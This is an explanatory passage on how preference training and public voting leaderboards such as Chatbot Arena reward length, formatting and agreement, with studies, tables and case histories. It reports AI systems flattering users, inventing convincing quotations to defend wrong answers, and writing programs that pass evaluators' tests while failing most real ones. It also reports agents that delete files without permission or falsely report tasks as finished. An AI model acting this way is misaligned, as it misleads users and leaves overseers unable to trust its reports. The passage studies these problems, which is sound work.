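Biased comparisons skew the ranking when developers use them only to rank finished models, but training on them also changes the model's answers, sometimes by far more than the bias in the data would suggest. An early example was the summarizer that learned to copy whole sentences in 2019.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose that raters care about quality but also slightly prefer longer answers, and that a reward model captures this correctly:

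reward = quality + γ × length

If an answer with 100 extra words beats an equally good one 55% of the time, then γ is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points per 100 words. This is a mild preference, since an answer would need about 500 extra words to make up for being one point worse.

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version in which training changes the probability of every possible answer by the same rule:

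new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the optimization. A smaller penalty for drifting from the starting point means a larger β.

How far each feature moves depends on how much it varied before training. Suppose the model's answers to a prompt average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, while their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points because the model can't do much better. If length and quality are unrelated and both follow a bell curve, the rule raises each feature's average by β times the feature's weight times its variance. With β = 30, quality improves by 30 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.3 points. Length, counted in hundreds of words, grows by 30 × 0.2 × 1 = 6, so the average answer goes from 300 words to 900. Length accounts for 80% of the resulting 1.5-point rise in reward.

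Almost none of the original answers came near 900 words, so raters never judged any that long. Raters might find such answers tiresome, but the comparisons don't show this, and the reward model still adds 0.2 points for every 100 words. The outcome would be better if the model's answers varied more in quality. With a standard deviation in quality of 0.5 points instead of 0.1, length would still triple, but quality would account for 86% of the gain.

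### Length in three experiments

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in models with 7 billion parameters, using three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains preferences inferred from upvotes on technical answers at Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, following prompts designed to make one of them worse, and no person judged them.

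| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

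To estimate how much of the reward gain was due to length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before and after training fell into the same groups, so the estimates are unreliable. In a second run, with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the shares due to length were 85%, 44% and 81%.

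The last row of the table comes from models trained without a reward model. Singhal and colleagues scored each answer only by how close it came to a target length, which was longer than the model's usual answers. Training on this score reproduced nearly all of normal RLHF's improvement over the supervised models, which had only imitated example answers. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as with normal RLHF, so most of the length that normal RLHF added there brought very little improvement.

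These win rates come from language models rather than human judges, and the models may favour long answers themselves. But length alone did not produce a high win rate. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the supervised WebGPT model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time, although the answers chosen this way averaged 141 tokens. They suspect that training towards a longer target, while staying close to the original model, led to more descriptive answers.

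Raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most of the comparisons and gave the two answers nearly equal scores. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Length is easier to learn from noisy choices than quality is, so the model can give length more weight than raters did. Developers can penalize length during training, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that this can leave a model overconfident and less accurate.

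### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with the user is another easy way for a model to score well, because it requires no knowledge of the subject. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a formula to predict the human choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was one of the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points.

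In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared several replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it favoured the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

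The test was deliberately tough, since each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. The 95% result may also reflect a bias against short replies, because the bare corrections gave no details.

Agreement is often appropriate, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three datasets agreed with the user's claims, and whether the claims deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

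Much of the gap came from valid claims. Raters didn't consistently reward agreement with invalid claims about moral or personal matters. For these, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even data full of valid claims could teach a model to agree in general.

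Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason for such differences, though nobody has tested it directly. People who judge answers to their own prompts may share the misconception in the prompt and so prefer the answer that repeats it. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, which fits the 23.4-point gap. But the overall gap was larger in Anthropic's data, where the instructions only told crowd workers to choose as if they had written the requests.

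Training can magnify a preference for either agreement or correction. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correction, which is equivalent to winning 55% of comparisons. With β = 10, the rule above multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time after training. If corrections score 0.2 points more instead, agreement falls to 3%.

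A few strong preferences can also outweigh many weak ones. If agreeing answers win 55% of the time in nine out of ten match-ups but lose 99% of the time in the tenth, correcting answers earn a higher reward on average. Light optimisation for that reward would then make the model less sycophantic. Heavy optimisation is less predictable, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the model more sycophantic instead.

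Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

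### More convincing without being more correct

Training can also make errors harder for people to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge whether answers from a model were correct, using versions of the model from before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer, and the argument for it, against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take about fifteen minutes to read in full. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own tests. People earned more for correct judgments in both tasks.

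RLHF raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were actually correct barely changed. Wen and colleagues also counted how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
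| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were as careful with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). But the errors were harder to spot. Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself or included irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented quotations and statistics more convincing. One program written after training passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

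When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not the training algorithm. Careful, untimed judgments didn't solve it, since the reward model built from them increased accepted errors as much as the one built from Chatbot Arena votes. A developer who tunes a model for a public leaderboard may run a similar risk.

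The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. The programming reward also came from automatic tests instead of human choices, although the researchers picked the tests to resemble the simple ones people write.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem in a product that 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account followed on 2 May.

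In the second account, OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes approve of an answer because it is agreeable. OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

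A thumbs-up is about as naive as collection gets, and the user is often judging an answer about their own ideas or behaviour.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it, but some testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because of the users' approval, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of immediate approval that the new reward encouraged.

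By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models early.

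OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no measurements of the individual changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. It's stronger evidence that a company can measure users' approval of a model, get a good result, and still have to withdraw the model within days of releasing it.

### Whether users still prefer agreement

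Users still seem to like sycophantic advice, even when it makes them behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. Half of the chatbots were set up to affirm the user's actions and half were not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the affirming version felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the affirming answers about 9% higher in quality. The difference was the same among people who only imagined being in a dispute.

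The participants may not have noticed the flattery, since they rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers as about equally objective (Fortune, 2026). This seems to conflict with the rewriting experiment, in which raters chose the flattering version only about half the time. The difference may be that flattery is easy to dismiss in an answer to a stranger's question, while support in a personal dispute can feel like good judgment.

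Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on tests of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on Wizwand, which collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in preliminary live tests. So a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy even though users like it.

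Models still agree with users when they shouldn't, and training isn't the only cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models in 2026 and found that inserting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### What training on preferences improves

RLHF can also produce real improvements. OpenAI's best summarizer of 2020 still usually beat the human-written summaries after the correction for length. Sharma and colleagues found that picking the answers Claude 2's reward model scored highest reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 had mixed effects, and some sycophancy was present before it began.

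Preference data can even reduce a reward model's reliance on style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared an open reward model trained on Anthropic's data with an earlier version that hadn't used it, and estimated how many points each version gave a text for various features. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs, up from 57%.

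Some of the remaining disagreement probably came from doubtful labels. On the pairs that both versions got wrong, GPT-4's choice matched the human choice only 34% of the time. GPT-4 also identified the features behind these estimates, so it isn't a fully independent check.

Longer answers can also be better. The supervised RLCD model in Singhal and colleagues' study averaged 59 tokens per answer, about three sentences, and many questions need a longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length on Stack, more than half of the reward gain remained.

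## Public voting on Chatbot Arena since 2023

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023 as a free website where anyone could compare two chatbots. It is now a company called Arena, which sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Its voting has most features of naive collection, including that nobody checks whether the answer a voter preferred was true.

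### Who votes and what the site checks

Voters can continue the conversation with both models before choosing, but few do. Chiang and colleagues report an average of 1.3 turns per conversation in January 2024, with prompts of about 95 tokens and answers of about 269. About 90,000 people had voted by then, fewer than three times each on average, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The founders expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models.

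The organizers discard conversations that name a model or its developer, since the voter would then know whose answer it was. An automatic filter flags unsafe requests, which made up 3% of the total. The organizers also tried a statistical test for odd voters, which compares a person's choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Chiang and colleagues tested it on 25 people who had typed gibberish or sent "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 odd voters. Because the test looks for people who vote differently from the majority, it can't detect a mistake that most voters make.

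The number of votes has grown quickly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper about the site, used about 30,000 votes. The public log held 1.8 million by August 2024, and Arena (2026) listed 9.2 million votes on 427 models in November 2026 for its text leaderboard alone. The site has separate leaderboards for images, video, web search and programming.

Arena's business has grown too. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported annualized revenue of \$100 million from paid evaluations. Investors valued the company at \$3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), which also reports tens of millions of visitors to the site a month. Arena therefore has a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks, although its rankings would be worth little to them if the public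 stopped trusting it.

### The founders' evidence for the votes

Chiang and colleagues compared the votes with expert judgments on 160 random battles (the site's word for comparisons) between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, acting as the experts, judged the answers without knowing which model had written them and used search engines to check facts, which took three to five minutes per battle.

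Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 90% of the time on one match-up and 79% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

But the chance level here is well above 50%, because nearly everyone preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama 2, voters picked it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would both pick GPT-4 Turbo in 72.6% of battles and both pick Llama 2 in 2.0%, so they would agree 74.6% of the time. The voters and this expert actually agreed 72.8% of the time. The same calculation for every pair of judges gives:

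| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | Below chance |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 18% |
| | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% | 20% |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% | 42% |
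| | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% | 16% |

The calculation ignores ties, and with so few battles each rate could be off by several points. Still, most of the raw agreement seems to come from everyone recognizing that GPT-4 Turbo was better. Voters picked the right winner in both match-ups but gave it a smaller lead than the experts did, possibly because they missed some of the weaker models' errors. This is decent evidence that votes can separate a strong model from a weak one, but much weaker evidence that they can separate models at the top of the leaderboard, which differ far less.

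The influence of surface features also depends on the prompt. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to sampled prompts, an earlier GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% of the time on movie recommendations. Surface features can influence the vote more when two models do a task about equally well.

### Llama 4 and private testing

Wen and colleagues showed that training a small model with a reward model built from Arena votes can teach it to mislead people. Large developers also have a reason to tune their models to win votes, because a high rank is good publicity. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the leaderboard listed a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for it. According to Surge AI, a company that sells expert data labelling, someone asked this version what time it was and got bold text, emojis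 and several bulleted options instead of an answer. A chatbot without access to a clock can say so in one sentence. But a critic picked this example, so it doesn't show how the model usually behaved.

Meta had many chances to learn what voters liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million battles, including some they collected from the site. They found that Arena let some developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the scores they wanted. In the month before the Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic laboratories had none.

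Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if the models are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same small model twice without telling the organizers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model, which had performed about equally well in their own tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

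A 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. If a developer submitted 27 copies of one model, the highest-scoring copy would on average score about two standard errors too high, or about 22 points. On the chess rating scale that Arena uses, that would make it appear to beat an equal opponent 53% of the time. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from submitting several variants, but they report about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, so their live experiment is a better guide.

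Real model variants differ in their responses as well as their luck, so a developer who keeps the one voters like best also selects for whatever voters reward, including any surface features they favour. If that model then collects many new votes, the effect of luck on its score fades, but the advantage from suiting voters' taste remains.

Access to the site's data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) shared 29.7%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Developers who run their own models see every prompt that voters send to those models, while developers whose models another company runs may request only a fifth of the data.

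To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model with different shares of it while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles Arena's prompts. The benefits on other tasks were limited, so the model had mostly improved at the kind of request Arena's voters make. The experiment doesn't show that Google or OpenAI trained on their Arena data in this way.

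Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the organizers about how rarely its own model appeared in battles. They disclose this, and they accept that private testing has legitimate uses, since developers often have to choose between several candidates. In December 2024 the organizers promised in a published policy to sample models consistently, but Singh and colleagues say the disparities continued. They recommend limiting the number of private variants at a time, for example to three, and banning the withdrawal of scores.

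Arena has since become more open in other respects. According to Arena (2026), it published its ranking software in December 2025 and a complete history of its leaderboards in April 2026. A history of leaderboards doesn't include private scores that never appeared on one.

### Surge AI's audit of 500 votes

Staff at Surge AI examined 500 votes from Chatbot Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. They argue that visitors skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence.

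In one easily checked example, a user asked about cake pans, and the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches (π × 4.5²), and the rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches (9 × 13). At equal depth, the rectangular pan holds about 1.8 times as much batter, so a baker who believed the winning answer could end up with a cake that overflows or is far too thin. The losing answer correctly noted the difference. In another case, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, an error that a voter might need to watch the film to notice.

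Surge says the cake-pan answer won because it looked more confident, but Chatbot Arena doesn't record voters' reasons. Surge also doesn't publish any measurement to support its two-second figure.

The 52% is hard to interpret because Surge doesn't describe how it chose the votes or who judged them. With 500 votes the random error is only about two points, but that is little reassurance if someone picked out suspicious cases. If the sample was random and contained only choices between A and B, 52% disagreement would mean that voters did no better than chance. Chiang and colleagues' experts disagreed with voters on only 17% to 27% of battles, but those battles were lopsided, and Surge may have looked at closer ones.

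The meaning of the observed 48% agreement also depends on how Surge counted "tie" and "both are bad" votes. If voters and auditors each chose A 35% of the time, B 35%, "tie" 10% and "both are bad" 20%, they would agree by chance only about 30% of the time. Agreement of 48% would then be poor but better than guessing, roughly a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Careful raters also disagree with each other. The researchers who labelled Reddit summaries at OpenAI in 2020 agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so Surge and the voters would still sometimes disagree even if the voters were very careful. Surge also profits when developers stop trusting free votes. The audit would be far more persuasive if Surge had published the sample, had two experts judge each vote independently, and reported separately on answers with checkable errors. The two examples show that voters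 sometimes choose plainly false answers, but the 52% figure doesn't establish how often this happens.

Arena has found clearer evidence of inattention in some of its data. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, so some of the people voting had come only to chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these voters tended to favour the answer on the left. This is a pure surface bias, because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. Arena now corrects for it in the Bradley–Terry model, as it does for length and formatting under style control.

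### Two votes that changed first place

Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias that voters share. It should average out random mistakes, but it may not do so at the top of the leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used a formula to estimate each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly.

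In a released set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed which model ranked first. Two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and the removed votes were the second-placed version's losses to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these affect scores more than expected results do. In a Bradley–Terry fit, each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the gap between the actual result and the predicted probability. If a top model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one loss cancels nineteen wins. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news release about the work, senior author Tamara Broderick suggests that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

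Other rankings varied in how easily they changed:

| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena's web-development leaderboard, voters | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, a language model as judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, expert raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

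MT-bench is a set of 80 questions designed to separate models, and most of its expert raters were graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the well-chosen questions probably explain why its ranking is harder to change than Arena's. But the ranking was also far more robust than Arena's when a language model judged the answers, so the questions, or a wider gap between the six models, may matter more than the experts.

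Removing a tiny share of carefully chosen games also changes a basketball ranking, even though nobody misjudges who won a game. When two competitors are nearly level, small changes can swap them. So the finding isn't evidence that Arena's votes are mostly bad, and two votes would not move a mediocre model to the top. But first place by a narrow margin deserves little attention. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard by seven points, which corresponds to winning about 51% of its battles against the runner-up.

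### Voters who became harder to please

A long-running leaderboard depends on voters judging in much the same way throughout. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tested whether they do, using 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that hadn't changed during that time. Voting is blind, so a model's reputation can't have affected the results.

The share of voters who chose "both are bad" for the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the order of the models held steady. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair kept the same share of the votes that named a winner, while the share of "both are bad" votes kept rising.

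A simple model explains how both can be true. Suppose a voter sees answers of quality *q*_A and *q*_B and will accept nothing below a standard *r*. The voter rejects both answers if

max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *r*

and otherwise picks the better one. If the answers are worth 6 and 5 out of 10, a voter with a standard of 5 chooses A. A year later the same voter may have a standard of 7 and reject both, though A is still better than B.

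The rise remained when the researchers accounted for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts, and it also appeared in the periods between changes to the site's design. A changing crowd can't be the whole explanation, because votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.9 points a month, although several people can share an address, so this tracks individuals only roughly. Newcomers in 2024 were also stricter from their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023.

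Voters most likely compare each answer with the best AI they have used recently. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet across the whole site voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

The drift is less of a problem for rankings based on comparisons than for thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Those clicks judge each response on its own, and a thumbs-up from 2023 may not mean the same thing as one from a year later. A developer can correct for the drift by keeping some old models in use as fixed reference points. When the researchers estimated the drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, the average monthly rise fell from 1.4 points to 0.2.

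Voters may have become stricter because they wanted more or because they noticed more errors, and the data can't distinguish between the two. If they had become much better at spotting errors, the stronger model might have won more often, but it didn't. The stable ranking also doesn't rule out bias, because a bias can stay the same over time.

### From votes to completed tasks

Comparing two answers side by side works less well when a model spends an hour writing a program. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Arena explains that the site assigns a model to each session at random, measures how the session goes, and compares each model's average with that of the other models, instead of using pairwise votes. Because the assignment is random, no model gets easier tasks except by luck.

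The first version combined five signals:

- whether the user clicked to approve or disapprove the finished task
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from an error on the command line
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Software can measure the last two regardless of the user's opinion, but the first three depend on it. A user who approves a report without checking its figures makes the same mistake as a voter who skims. Users do have more at stake than voters, though, because many bring their own work and will find out if a program doesn't run.

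Measures like these can introduce new flaws. According to the changelog for 30 September, the third signal gave models credit for fixing mistakes but none for avoiding them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. The fourth had a similar flaw because it counted only sessions where something had gone wrong. Arena has changed both signals.

Arena has also begun to measure some of what voters miss. In July 2026 it added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. On 8 October it launched the Alignment Index, which compares how often agents misbehave in real sessions. The index covers unauthorized actions, false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source) and "deceptive completion" (falsely reporting that a task is finished). The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models ranked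 near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth.

Deceptive completion is a particular problem for rankings that rely on approval, because a user who believes the false report has good reason to click "approve". Arena found that newer models generally did better on the index, but that even the most advanced sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they never ran.

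## Correcting votes for style after they are cast

Arena can't make its voters check facts, but it can adjust the scores after they vote. If longer answers tend to win, an analyst can estimate how much the extra length raised their scores and subtract that amount. This adjustment needs no new votes and can change a ranking a great deal, but it's much harder to show that the new ranking is more accurate.

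### How the correction works

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each surface feature:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + Σ γ × d)

For each feature, *d* is the difference between the two answers (in length, say), and γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. Σ sums over all the features. An analyst fits the γs and the scores together, then ranks the models by the scores alone, which estimate how often each model would win if the answers matched in style.

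Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than B's, and γ for length is 0.25. Length then accounts for 0.25 of the 0.41 points, and at equal lengths A would win only 54% of the time.

The analyst can estimate γ without reading the answers, because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, A's strength can't explain the difference, since A is the same model throughout. The formula therefore attributes the difference to length.

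The method comes from a benchmark without human voters. In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much length affected these judgments. Against its own ordinary answers, the baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons when prompted to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. They then fitted a formula with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and set the length term to zero. This changed the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%.

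The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. But Arena's voters favour long answers too, so the increase suggests only that GPT-4 Turbo favoured them more than those voters did.

Developers can exploit a correction as well as the bias it targets. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered answers won 3.7% of comparisons, but the correction formula counted the losses as effects of length and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting the size of the formula's length term lowered the estimate to 12.2%.

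### What happened to the rankings

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied the method to Arena's votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024). They corrected for length and for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. They divided each difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

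Length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, and Arena's published γ for length was 0.249. One standard deviation of extra length would therefore raise a model's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. *RSI Arena* applied the same correction to two sets of its own votes and estimated γ at 0.17 and 0.39, so the effect of length varies between sets of votes.

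In 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, and called this "sentiment control". A language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. When the ranking also controlled for emoji and tone, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard both fell.

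Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard, where users of the company's own chat application vote. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

Scale AI's users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Correcting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. But this version is slower because it reasons before it answers, and Scale AI found that this helps on difficult prompts. Correcting for loading time may therefore also remove credit for better answers.

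### The French votes

The most detailed test uses votes from Compar:IA, a site like Chatbot Arena that the French government opened in 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 French votes that named a winner, covering 116 models. Zilinskas works for the site. They estimated how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

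| Feature | Considered alone | With the other four in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
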